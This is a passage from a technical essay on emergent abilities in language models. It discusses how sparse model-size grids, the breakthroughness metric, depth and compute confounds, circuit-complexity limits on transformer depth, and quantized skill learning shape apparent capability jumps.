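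Differences between model families can therefore be an artefact of the sizes tested. Wei and colleagues report that average MMLU scores for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla stay near chance up to about 10 billion parameters and rise well above it at 175, 280 and 70 billion respectively. Those sizes differ by up to a factor of four, but the next smaller models had 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and 7.1 billion in the other two families, so a common threshold anywhere between 13 billion and 70 billion would produce the same three results. On basic arithmetic, GPT-3's scores began to rise sharply between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's between 29 billion and 69 billion (the survey's text gives 68 billion). These ranges don't overlap, so the families do seem to differ on arithmetic.

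Even on a fine grid, a single training run per size can misplace the threshold, because some runs of a given size learn a task and others fail. A similar sampling problem affects measurements over training time. The results in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) depend on how often the Pythia developers saved a copy of each model, which was every 1,000 steps for most of a 143,000-step run. On a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring copies. The rise therefore took less than about 0.7% of training, but it could have been gradual within those 1,000 steps.

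To find the jump, Baherwani and colleagues used binary search. They tested a copy from the middle of the run, discarded the half that couldn't contain the change, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method assumes that an ability doesn't disappear and come back after it first appears. They checked for such reversals and found that the assumption held. A binary search for a threshold across model sizes needs the same check, since dips are possible there too.

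### Can a single score detect a jump?

BIG-Bench's breakthroughness score is the one that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to look for possible jumps. For a curve that only rises, and with an odd number of steps, its formula reduces to

$$E = \frac{\text{largest model's score} - \text{smallest model's score}}{\text{median step}}$$

With an even number of steps, the denominator is the square root of the average of the two middle squared steps. The median is a sensible choice because one very large step raises the total range without raising the typical step. A climb in equal steps through m sizes gives a score of m − 1.

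For the logistic curve above, the four-size grid has steps of 0.09, 3.2 and 94.3 points. The median is 3.2, so the score is 97.6 divided by 3.2, or about 30. On the 13-size grid, the two middle steps are 3.1 and 4.6 points, and the score is 25. That still suggests a dramatic jump, even though the curve looked continuous on this finer grid.

This is because the score tends to grow with the number of sizes. A steady climb scores 3 on four sizes and 12 on thirteen. Dividing the score by the number of steps between sizes makes the comparison fairer and brings out the difference between the two plots. A steady climb then always scores 1, while the coarse grid scores 10 and the fine grid 2.1.

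But it doesn't stop the score from depending on how many very small models a team includes. Adding six smaller models to the 13-size grid, down to about 16 million parameters, raises the score from 25 to about 385, because their accuracy is practically zero and the median step shrinks. The part of the curve where accuracy rises doesn't change. Wei mentions a related point by the linguist Tal Linzen about the definition of emergence. A model with one or two parameters will perform at random on almost anything, so nearly every task has a flat start if the grid begins low enough.

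On real tests, noise determines how small the median step can get. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores give a breakthroughness of 321 on all eight sizes and 228 on the four public ones. The median step across the eight sizes is a quarter of a percentage point, or five of the 2,000 sums, so a few more or fewer lucky guesses by the small models would change the result substantially. If more than half of the steps had been exactly zero, the formula would have divided by zero.

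The hidden jump in the earlier example also barely raises breakthroughness. Scores of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% give a value of 4, compared with 3 for a steady climb. A denser grid wouldn't help much, because a single unusual step has little effect on the median and counts only once in the total range.

The formula uses model sizes only to order the results. A 90-point step across a 26-fold gap in size counts the same as one across a doubling, though only the second is strong evidence of a sharp rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treat a high score as only suggesting emergence, and they also used a list that Wei had labelled by hand. Looking at the plots is probably a better method, as long as one also checks the gaps between model sizes.

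### Sparse sizes as an explanation for emergence

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo list three factors that can together make a smooth trend look like a jump: the choice of metric, a test set too small to measure weak models, and too few models at large sizes. The paper's abstract and experiments are mostly about the metric, and much less about the sparse grid.

The closest thing to a demonstration is an appendix experiment with classifiers of handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only when a whole group of digits was classified correctly, the curve resembled a published jump in GPT-3's performance on a task about mapping concepts onto a small grid world. They say the resemblance is especially strong when the model sizes are sparse.

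This experiment combines a strict metric with a thin grid, so it doesn't show how much each contributes, but a small calculation can separate their effects. Suppose four networks of increasing size classify single digits with accuracies of 50%, 80%, 90% and 98%. If a group has five digits and errors are independent, the networks get 3%, 33%, 59% and 90% of groups entirely right. The strict metric lowers the smallest network's score from 50% to 3% and shifts the improvement toward larger sizes, but the scores still rise in three similar steps. If the two middle networks are left out, those steps appear as a single 87-point jump.

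In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considers the strongest form of the sparse-grid objection, that accuracy must improve smoothly if the tested sizes are close enough together. On this view, a model with 1,000,000 parameters surely won't score 50% on a two-option test while one with 1,000,001 scores 90%. Wei replies that nobody has a grid that fine. Even if the curve were smooth, he adds, accuracy would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part. He notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but some behaviours can't be predicted even from a model trained with half the compute.

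The reply defends the claim that the rise was unpredictable, and it seems right about that. Adding sizes between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters wouldn't have helped someone who had only the smaller models to extrapolate from. But the reply largely gives up the claim that the rise is sharp, because if a denser grid might show a smooth curve, a jump across a wide gap in size isn't evidence that accuracy rose suddenly.

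A weakness of this objection is that two models that differ by one parameter are still separate training runs. Zhao and colleagues found tasks on which runs of the same size split into clear successes and failures, so two nearly identical models could score 50% and 90%. It is reasonable to expect smoothness from the average over many runs, but single runs don't have to follow it.

Wide gaps between model sizes also can't explain every reported jump. LaMDA's grid is the finest in the survey, with its largest models separated by factors of 2.4 and 2.0, and Wei and colleagues still classify several BIG-Bench tasks as emergent on it. On six of those tasks, scores stay close to chance up to about 27 billion parameters and then rise. The rise therefore starts within a fairly narrow range of model sizes, but parameter count wasn't the only thing that changed over that range.

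### Other things that change along the grid

LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model trained on 132 billion tokens. The next model up, with 69 billion parameters, trained on 292 billion, and the largest, with 137 billion, on 674 billion. LaMDA's arithmetic scores rose sharply between the 29- and 69-billion-parameter models, where parameters increased 2.4-fold, training text 2.2-fold, and training compute 5.2-fold. If accuracy depends on compute, the rise looks about half as wide on a logarithmic parameter axis as on a logarithmic compute axis.

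The effect is stronger for Chinchilla, whose largest model has 9.9 times as many parameters as the next largest but used about 66 times as much compute. Among LaMDA's small models, the 453-million-parameter model used slightly less compute than the 262-million-parameter model because it trained on much less text. Those two points would swap places on a compute axis, so accuracy that improved smoothly with compute would show a small dip when plotted against size.

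The shape of the network also changes unevenly. A transformer has a depth, which is its number of layers, and a width, which includes the number of attention heads in each layer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a study of models that take both images and text, the four sizes of Qwen3-VL have these shapes:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28 | 16 |
| 4B | 36 | 32 |
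| 8B | 36 | 32 |
| 32B | 64 | 64 |

From 4B to 8B, neither number changes, so the extra parameters must be elsewhere, such as in longer internal vectors. From 8B to 32B, the depth nearly doubles. If a task required 50 layers, accuracy on it would jump between those two models, and a plot of accuracy against parameter count would suggest a threshold between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. But a wide network with 40 billion parameters and only 36 layers would still fail the task.

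On one task in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), the model gave the right second letter both times on 48% of test pairs at 2B, 92.5% at 4B, about 97% at 8B and 100% at 32B. Most of the improvement came between 2B and 4B, and the 4B model also had eight more layers and twice as many heads. This illustrates why a steep step between two neighbouring sizes is weak evidence that the number of parameters is what matters. The results don't show that depth or heads caused the improvement either, because the model at 4B had little room left to improve.

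Filling a gap in the grid with a model from another family can create a dip that isn't an effect of scale. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of small models that operate software tools, placed a 3.7-billion-parameter model from IBM between Qwen3.5 models of 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters. The study warns that a model from another family can be weaker than the smaller model below it, and reports the trend within the Qwen family separately. In one of its comparisons, even a 35.5-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, had earlier scored lower than the 4.7-billion Qwen model on the same eighteen tasks.

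The same caution applies to different versions within a family. *Written Once, Read Differently* includes Qwen3-4B and a later release built on the same base model with different further training. Both have 4.0 billion parameters, so choosing one over the other could change the accuracy plotted at that size.

### Choosing the spacing

How fine a grid needs to be depends on the narrowest rise that a team wants to recognize as gradual. Let W be the suspected transition width and r the gap between neighbouring sizes. The number of gaps that fit into the transition is

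$$m = \frac{\ln W}{\ln r}$$

For a logistic curve, the largest share of the rise that can fall into one gap is

$$s = \frac{9^{1/m} - 1}{9^{1/m} + 1}$$

This worst case happens when the two sizes lie symmetrically around the middle of the curve. For the exact-match curve from earlier, the shares are within about two points of these. The table applies the formula to the 7.6-fold transition in the example and to the 22-fold and 478-fold transitions that exact match gives for exponents of 1 and 0.5.

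| Gaps per transition, m | Gap if W = 7.6 | Gap if W = 22 | Gap if W = 478 | Largest share of the rise in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 22 | 478 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 22 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 35% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 27% |

A reasonable rule is to use at least three gaps per transition, by setting r to the cube root of W. Then no single step can contain much more than a third of the rise, and at least three sizes will land between the 10% and 90% points. For a 7.6-fold transition, this means roughly doubling the model size each time. If one step still contains most of the rise, the transition is narrower than the team suspected, though the grid can't show how much narrower.

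The compute needed to train the smaller models in a grid depends on how the amount of training text changes with model size. If every model trains on the same amount, compute is proportional to size, and the smaller models on a long doubling grid together use about as much compute as the largest model. If the amount of text grows in proportion to size, compute grows with the square of size, and the smaller models add only about a third. On a tenfold grid, they add about 11% in the first case and 1% in the second. Training several models at each size, to average out random variation between runs, multiplies all of these figures.

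The GPT-3 family shows why large gaps between model sizes persist. According to the compute figures that Wei and colleagues list, its seven smaller models together used about 14% as much compute as the 175-billion-parameter model. Three more models, at about 25, 48 and 91 billion parameters, would have filled the last gap so that each model was about twice the size of the one before. Training those three on the same amount of text would have taken about 94% as much compute as training the largest model, and nobody needed them for anything except showing how sharp the jump was.

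It takes less compute to start with a coarse grid and then add one model at the geometric mean of the two sizes on either side of the jump. In the logistic example, that model would have 34 billion parameters and need about 20% of the largest model's compute if both were trained on the same amount of text. It would score 54%, splitting the 94-point step into steps of 51 and 43. If it had scored 3% or 98%, the rise would have to lie within a fivefold gap in size, and a second model could narrow that gap to a factor of 2.3.

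This approach only works where the plot already shows a large step. The hidden jump at 3 billion parameters doesn't show up that way, so finding one like it requires evenly spaced model sizes over the whole range. At small sizes, this takes relatively little compute. If each model size is double the last, training all the models up to 10 billion parameters takes about 11% as much compute as training one 175-billion-parameter model, given the same amount of text for each model.

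## Do some tasks need a minimum depth or width?

Some artificial tasks need a minimum depth or width, at least when the input is long enough and the answer has to be exactly right. Theorists have proved that certain tasks made of sequential steps need either enough layers or a much wider network, and small transformers trained on one such task improve abruptly once they have enough layers. These theorems don't give a threshold for MMLU or three-digit addition, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and because a real model can guess, use a shortcut or write out its intermediate steps.

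### Two meanings of "circuit"

People sometimes explain a jump by saying that only the larger model has room for the necessary circuit. They may mean a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT that computes a function of some bits. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which have to act one after another.

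They may also mean a learned circuit, a set of components that work together inside a trained network, as in Hu and colleagues' explanation of accelerated emergence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this usage differs from the formal one. A limit on Boolean circuits holds for every setting of a model's weights, regardless of training, but a small model may lack a learned circuit only because training failed to find it.

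### Why one forward pass is shallow

A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and a number of gates at most polynomial in n. Constant depth means that the limit on consecutive steps is the same for an input of a million bits as for an input of ten. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use threshold gates, which check in a single step whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

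Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0, provided that the vector at each position takes up only c log n bits. With so few bits, a vector has only n^c possible values. Any function of it is a table with n^c rows, and a circuit of depth 3 can look up the right row. Table lookups of this kind cover the embedding of each token, the comparison of two positions, the weighting of one position's contribution, and the step that combines the attention heads. The remaining work in each layer is to add up numbers from all n positions, which threshold gates can do (approximately, as real hardware does) at some constant depth s. Every position can do its work at the same time, so a transformer with L layers needs a circuit of depth

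$$3 + (9 + 2s)L$$

This depth doesn't depend on n, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody knows whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two differ, as most theorists expect, no fixed-depth transformer can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every input length in one pass.

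The result also rules out little at realistic input lengths. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 16,000 bits. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of 2,048 is 11, so c would have to be about 1,450 and the lookup tables would have about n^1,450 rows. Merrill and Sabharwal say that the limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that transformers may easily solve the same problems when n is small.

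Membership in TC0 also cannot explain why a large model succeeds where a small one fails, because both are in TC0. Explaining the difference would require a theorem that compares different depths.

### One layer fewer, many more parameters

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved such a theorem for chains of lookups. Suppose a prompt contains three tables. One gives each person's city, another gives the mayor for each city and year, and the last gives an adviser for each mayor and subject. The question names a person, a year and a subject and asks for the adviser. With L tables, the model has to compute

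$$i_1 = f_1(w_1),\quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1),\quad \ldots,\quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1})$$

where the w's come from the question. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do this with a number of parameters that grows only like a power of log n. With L layers, the number must grow like a power of n itself. To see how far apart these are, compare (log₂ n)² with the square root of n. At a million tokens they are about 400 and 1,000, and at a trillion tokens about 1,600 and 1,000,000.

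The proof relies on the one-way flow of information in GPT-style models, where each position can use only the text up to that point. In the hard version of the task, the table needed last comes first in the prompt and the question comes at the end, so the computation at the tables' positions can't depend on the question. Each layer acts as one round of messages passed forward through the prompt. The number of heads, the size of each head and the numerical precision together limit the size of those messages. Chen and colleagues show that if the messages are too small, many different versions of the table needed last lead to the same messages after L rounds, even though they require different answers.

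This theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but its exact condition is very weak. It excludes an L-layer model only if

$$H d p \le n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits of precision. Twelve heads of dimension 64 at 16 bits give a product of 12,288. For a one-layer model of that width, the condition holds only if the input has more than about 10^65 tokens, and for two layers the figure is about 10^1,047. Real models may well hit a limit much earlier than the proof can show, but the theorem doesn't say where.

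### A lookup task with a visible threshold

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a chain of lookups that small models can learn. Given a string of letters such as "baebcabebdea", the task is to give the letter reached after k lookups. The first lookup goes from the final a back to the previous a, then to the letter after it, which is b. The second goes from that b back to the previous b, then to the letter after it, which is c.

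This seems to need k steps in a row, but far fewer layers are enough. In the first layer, every position notes the letter before it. In the second, every position finds the target of its own single lookup. From then on each layer can double the distance, because a position that knows its target can copy what the target has already found. Two lookups become four, then eight. The number of layers in this construction is

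$$\text{depth}(k) = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Going from 16 lookups to 1,024 takes only six more layers. The same trick fails on the chain of tables above, because each link there also needs a piece of the question, so positions can't prepare their links in advance.

Sanford and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style transformers on strings of about 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Each model learned all values of k up to 16 at once, with fresh random strings at every training step.

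| Lookups, k | Layers needed in the construction | Parameters of the trained model with that depth | Lookups it learned with small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 413,440 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 611,712 | up to 2 |
| 4 to 7 | 4 | 809,984 | up to 4 |
| 8 to 15 | 5 | 1,008,256 | up to 8 |
| 16 to 31 | 6 | 1,206,528 | up to 16 (the most tested) |

The two-layer model got at least 10% of letters wrong on every task with more than one lookup. The three-layer model got at most 1% wrong on one and two lookups, but its error rose quickly from three lookups on, even though three layers are enough for three lookups. So the trained models match the formula when the number of lookups, k, is a power of two, but do worse than it predicts for values in between.

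On 16 lookups, the six-layer model did well, while the four-layer model got 61% of letters wrong, which is still better than the 75% expected from random guessing among four letters. Sanford and colleagues suggest that the small alphabet and the models' width let the models infer something about the answer without following the chain.

In one test of the six-layer model on 16 lookups, attention heads in layers two to six lined up with the results of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 lookups. The theoretical construction uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. In the four-layer model on the same task, the later heads didn't line up strongly with any of these intermediate results. The six-layer model therefore learned a circuit similar but not identical to the theoretical one, and the four-layer model, which fails at the task, lacks it.

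On a plot against parameter count, accuracy on 16 lookups would jump very steeply, from 39% to nearly perfect while the model grows by a factor of only 1.5. But parameter count is the wrong variable here. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, so a wide four-layer model with 3.2 million parameters performed roughly like the narrow five-layer model with 1 million. The narrow six-layer model, with 1.2 million, should beat the wide four-layer model on 16 lookups, so a plot that included both would show accuracy falling as parameters increased.

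A benchmark that mixed different numbers of lookups would hide the thresholds. Suppose it contained equal shares of all values of k from 1 to 16, and that models scored 25%, the level of chance, on anything they hadn't learned. Based on the table, average accuracy would be about 30%, 34%, 44%, 63% and 100% for models with two to six layers. Each added layer would bring a larger gain than the one before, but no single layer would raise the average from chance to 100%.

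The proof that shallower models must fail is weaker than the experiment suggests. It assumes a widely used conjecture about parallel computing, which is that distinguishing one large ring of connected points from two rings half its size takes a number of communication rounds that grows with the logarithm of the ring's size. It also requires the width times the number of heads to grow more slowly than k. In the experiment, that product was at least 512 and k was at most 16. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the four-layer models solving 16 lookups, so the threshold in the table is an experimental finding.

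### Shortcuts that need less depth

Logarithmic depth, meaning a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length, is enough for many other tasks that look sequential. Sanford and colleagues prove that it is enough for working out which points in a network are connected. Merrill and Sabharwal also study transformers of this depth in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) covers a wide class of such tasks. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. Following it step by step through T symbols would take T layers. A transformer can instead work out what each pair of neighbouring symbols does to the state, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so depth grows only with log T. Some automata need even less depth. For example, a single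 layer can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by counting them with attention and checking the remainder after dividing by 2.

The number of steps a person would take is therefore a poor guide to the minimum depth. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training discovers such shortcuts, but the learned versions often failed at sequence lengths that didn't appear in training. If a benchmark's questions all have similar lengths, a model could score well with a shortcut that fails on longer ones.

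Some automata seem to have no constant-depth shortcut. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one built from the 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking the same. The model reads n rotations and has to name the single rotation equal to their combined result, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. The paper puts the task's "ceiling", meaning the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach, at the guessing rate once n is large. That result must rest on an unproved assumption, because Liu and colleagues show that an unconditional proof would settle a major open question about TC0.

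He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer in one pass, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. With two layers, accuracy had collapsed by 16 rotations, and with four layers by 64. With eight layers, it was still 88.6% at 64. The two-, four- and eight-layer models could follow the sequence correctly for about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. From two to four layers, each added layer nearly doubled that length, as in the lookup task. From four to eight, each added layer multiplied it by only about 1.4. With only three depths tested, it is hard to say whether the task or the training caused the slowdown.

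Accuracy follows these limits only loosely, as a related task from the same experiments shows. The task uses another set of 60 elements with a different rule for combining them, and this rule has an exact constant-depth solution. At a length of 128, the four-layer models scored 25%. They had learned the part of the answer that depends only on how often each element occurs, which narrows the 60 possibilities to four, and they guessed among those. Their score was 15 times the guessing rate, so a model can score well above chance without solving the task. According to He and colleagues, the models missed the other 75 points because training didn't find the exact solution.

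### Written working changes the limit

These limits apply to a single forward pass. When a model writes a token and reads it back, the next pass can build on the result, so a hundred written tokens allow a hundred passes in a row. Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, can therefore get around a limit on depth.

The number of tokens a transformer writes before answering affects which problems it can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with logarithmic precision can still solve only problems in TC0 if it writes a number of tokens proportional to log n. If the number can grow like a power of n, an idealized type of transformer can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. Chen and colleagues prove that a one-layer model can solve the chain of tables by writing down each of the L intermediate results, while a small L-layer model that answers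 directly can't.

Small transformers trained by He and colleagues show the same effect. Models that learned to write the running result after every rotation scored 100% at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance. Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, also stayed at chance.

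The results for large models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When it wrote out its reasoning, the largest model scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any length. He and colleagues take this as agreement with their theorems, but the models did equally badly on two tasks of the same form that constant-depth circuits can solve, one of which is just addition with a remainder. Four steps is also a very short sequence for networks of this size. More likely, the models had never learned to do such steps without writing them down.

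A threshold in model size can therefore depend on how researchers run the test. If models can write out their working, the jump may appear at a much smaller size or disappear. GPT-3 answered its three-digit sums directly, the setting where limited depth could matter most. But there are only a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so a fixed table could hold every answer, and no theorem about growing inputs implies that these sums need a model of any particular size.

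### How to test for a threshold on a natural benchmark

Suppose benchmark accuracy jumps between two models that differ in depth as well as parameter count, as the 8B and 32B sizes of Qwen3-VL do. To find out whether depth is the reason, researchers would have to train models that vary depth and width separately, and see whether narrow, deep models succeed where wide, shallow ones fail. They would need to try several widths, because extra width made up for a missing layer in the lookup experiments.

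Better results from a deeper model don't prove that a task needs a minimum depth. When Sanford and colleagues trained on only 1,000 strings, their four-layer model did poorly on three lookups and their six-layer model did far better. The six-layer model did three single lookups, one after another, in its last three layers, instead of using the doubling trick. With unlimited training strings, a four-layer model of the same shape learned the task. So when training data is limited, a benchmark score could jump between four and six layers even though four layers are enough for the task.

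Researchers should therefore also train the shallow models directly on the task, with plenty of data and many seeds. The supposed threshold is too high if even one of these models succeeds. If they all fail, the minimum capacity (the smallest depth or width at which some training run learns the task) is probably higher, though better training might still succeed. A proof that no choice of weights works in a model of that size would be stronger evidence, but it would have to apply to the benchmark's input lengths and the accuracy in question, not just to perfect accuracy on arbitrarily long inputs.

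If researchers can sort the questions by how many steps depend on earlier steps, they can run another check on whether depth is the limit. If it is, the number of layers needed should rise regularly with the number of dependent steps, such as by one layer each time the steps double. The shallow models should still answer one-step questions about the same facts. If they can't, they may lack the knowledge. They should also catch up when they can write out their working, but not when they can write only filler. Catching up isn't proof on its own, since the Qwen3 models also needed to write out their working on tasks that don't require depth.

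Using MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, He and colleagues ran part of this check on four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the written reasoning with filler lowered each model's accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. That left accuracies of 13% to 33%, with the largest model scoring highest, so larger models seem to solve more of these problems in one pass. But depth, width and training all differ between those models, and nobody knows how much depth the problems need. The gain could come from extra layers, better knowledge of mathematics, or more memorised answers.

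## Why can a model fail to learn a task that it has room for?

A model can fail to learn a task it has room for because other tasks in the training data use up the room first. Training lowers the average loss, so when neurons are limited, they tend to serve the skills that lower it most, which are usually the common ones. Only models with capacity left over learn the rare skills. Accuracy on a task that needs a rare skill can therefore jump at some model size while the average loss barely changes, and that size depends on the training data.

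### Many sudden gains, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a language model learns consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm, or a simple rule such as how to continue a numbered list, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that the frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, the share of predictions that need it is

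$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the loss on a prediction is b before the model learns the quantum it needs, and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, so the part of the loss above a falls as N^(−α). A frequency exponent of α + 1 therefore gives a loss exponent of α.

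Learning the nth quantum lowers this reducible loss by a fraction of about α/n. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 on the Pythia models. At that value, learning the 5,000th quantum lowers the reducible loss by less than 0.002%, but a task that depends on that quantum alone goes from chance to a perfect score.

The table below shows this for an invented case in which each quantum takes up 1 million parameters. Every question on the first four-option test needs quantum 5,000. Each question on the second needs one quantum, and the ranks of these quanta are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 16,000.

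| Model size (parameters) | Quanta learned | Reducible loss, relative to the first row | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 billion | 2,000 | 94% | 25% | 44% |
| 4 billion | 4,000 | 89% | 25% | 63% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 84% | 100% | 81% |
| 16 billion | 16,000 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

With each doubling, the loss falls by the same factor, while accuracy jumps on the first test and rises steadily on the second. This fits the earlier description of a benchmark as a set of questions with different thresholds, and it also explains why each threshold lies where it does.

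It might also explain why GPT-3's loss on three-digit sums fell so much faster than its overall loss. If addition depends on a few quanta of similar rank, the loss on sums drops when models learn those quanta, while the average loss over all text keeps falling slowly. Nobody has identified such quanta for addition.

### From parity puzzles to real text

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that fits their assumptions. Each input contains 100 bits and a label showing which of 500 versions of a puzzle applies. Each version has its own three bit positions, and the network must predict whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. The frequency of the kth most common version is proportional to k^(−1.4), so α is 0.4.

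They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Networks learned each version only above a rough threshold width, and they generally learned the common versions at smaller widths. Averaged over all versions, the loss fell roughly as a power law, although the exponents did not match the theory exactly when they varied α. Many sharp steps can therefore add up to a smooth curve, at least when the data consist of separate puzzles.

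Results on real text are messier. The average loss of the Pythia models followed a power law over the six smallest sizes tested, but the seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens polygenic, a term from genetics, meaning that predicting them draws on many quanta. On some other tokens, the loss dropped at a single size.

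The idea that everything a model learns is discrete is hard to test, because enough small steps will add up to any gradual curve. The individual drops could also be noise, since each model size was trained only once. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tries to measure the frequencies of real quanta, but the result is only weak evidence that they follow the predicted power law. The paper takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and groups them by gradient, which is the direction in which each token's loss changes the parameters. The sizes of the groups should fall with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. But the paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about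 −1.1 on the parity puzzles, where the true exponent was −1.4.

### How quickly one skill appears

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, calculated how each parity skill should develop. Their mathematical model has a ready-made function that solves each puzzle, so it only has to learn how strongly to use that function. The strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitates a network with two layers. The larger one number is, the faster the other grows, so the strength rises slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off near its target. Over training time T it follows a logistic curve:

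$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + B\,e^{-c\,p_k T}}$$

Here R_k is the strength of skill k, S is its target, p_k is its frequency, and B and c are constants. A skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. With α = 0.6, as in the main experiments, the fifth skill takes about 13 times as long as the first.

As a network grows, the predicted strength of each skill follows a ramp rather than a smooth S-curve. In the networks that Nam and colleagues trained, a skill needed about four hidden neurons, and their mathematical model assigns neurons to the most common skills first. It therefore predicts that the fifth most common skill is absent up to 16 neurons, then gains a quarter of its full strength with each of the next four. Every ramp is four neurons wide, so the ramps for less common skills look steeper on a logarithmic axis. The second skill goes from absent to full strength as the network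 grows from 4 neurons to 8, an increase of 100%. The fifth needs an increase of 25%, and the hundredth would need only about 1%.

The mathematical model, calibrated on networks that learned a single skill, predicted fairly well when networks trained on five skills would learn each one. The results for width varied a lot because some networks used neurons for a rarer skill ahead of a more common one. The mathematical model assumes the order of learning, so the support for that order comes from the trained networks.

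A model can have enough room for a task and still not learn it, because more common tasks take up that room. Each of the five puzzles takes four hidden neurons to solve completely, so a network with ten could solve any one of them. Trained on all five, it would typically use eight neurons for the two most common puzzles and have too few left to solve any of the others completely.

A model can also fail to learn a skill because its training data contain too few examples of it. Nam and colleagues found that networks with plenty of neurons needed roughly 800 examples to learn a skill.

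### Which features a narrow network keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that the usual loss formula implies that small enough models would not learn the rare skills, however long they trained. The formula has separate terms for model size and data, and unlimited data removes only the data term.

When a team splits its compute optimally between model size and data, the size and data terms in the loss formula are about equal, so the model's reducible loss is about twice its size term. A smaller model with unlimited data can match that loss only if it has at least roughly 2^(−1/α) times as many parameters, where α is the size exponent. That is 22% of the larger model's parameters with the exponent of 0.46 that Huang and colleagues quote, and 13% with the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Any smaller model will have a higher loss however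 much text it is trained on, provided the formula still holds with so much data.

This argument doesn't reveal what the small model fails to learn. To find out, Huang and colleagues analysed a network that learns a mixture of simple regression tasks. It compresses 1,024 input numbers into w neurons, and a separate linear readout for each task turns those neurons into predictions. Each task depends on its own features, which are directions in the input that no other task uses. If task k makes up a share π_k of the data, and its feature j has strength λ_kj (the part of that task's loss the feature can remove), the feature's utility is

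$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

The features don't overlap, so w neurons have room for w of them, and keeping a feature lowers the average loss by its utility. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore keeps the w most useful features. If μ_i is the i-th largest utility, the remaining loss is

$$L_w = \sum_{i>w}\mu_i$$

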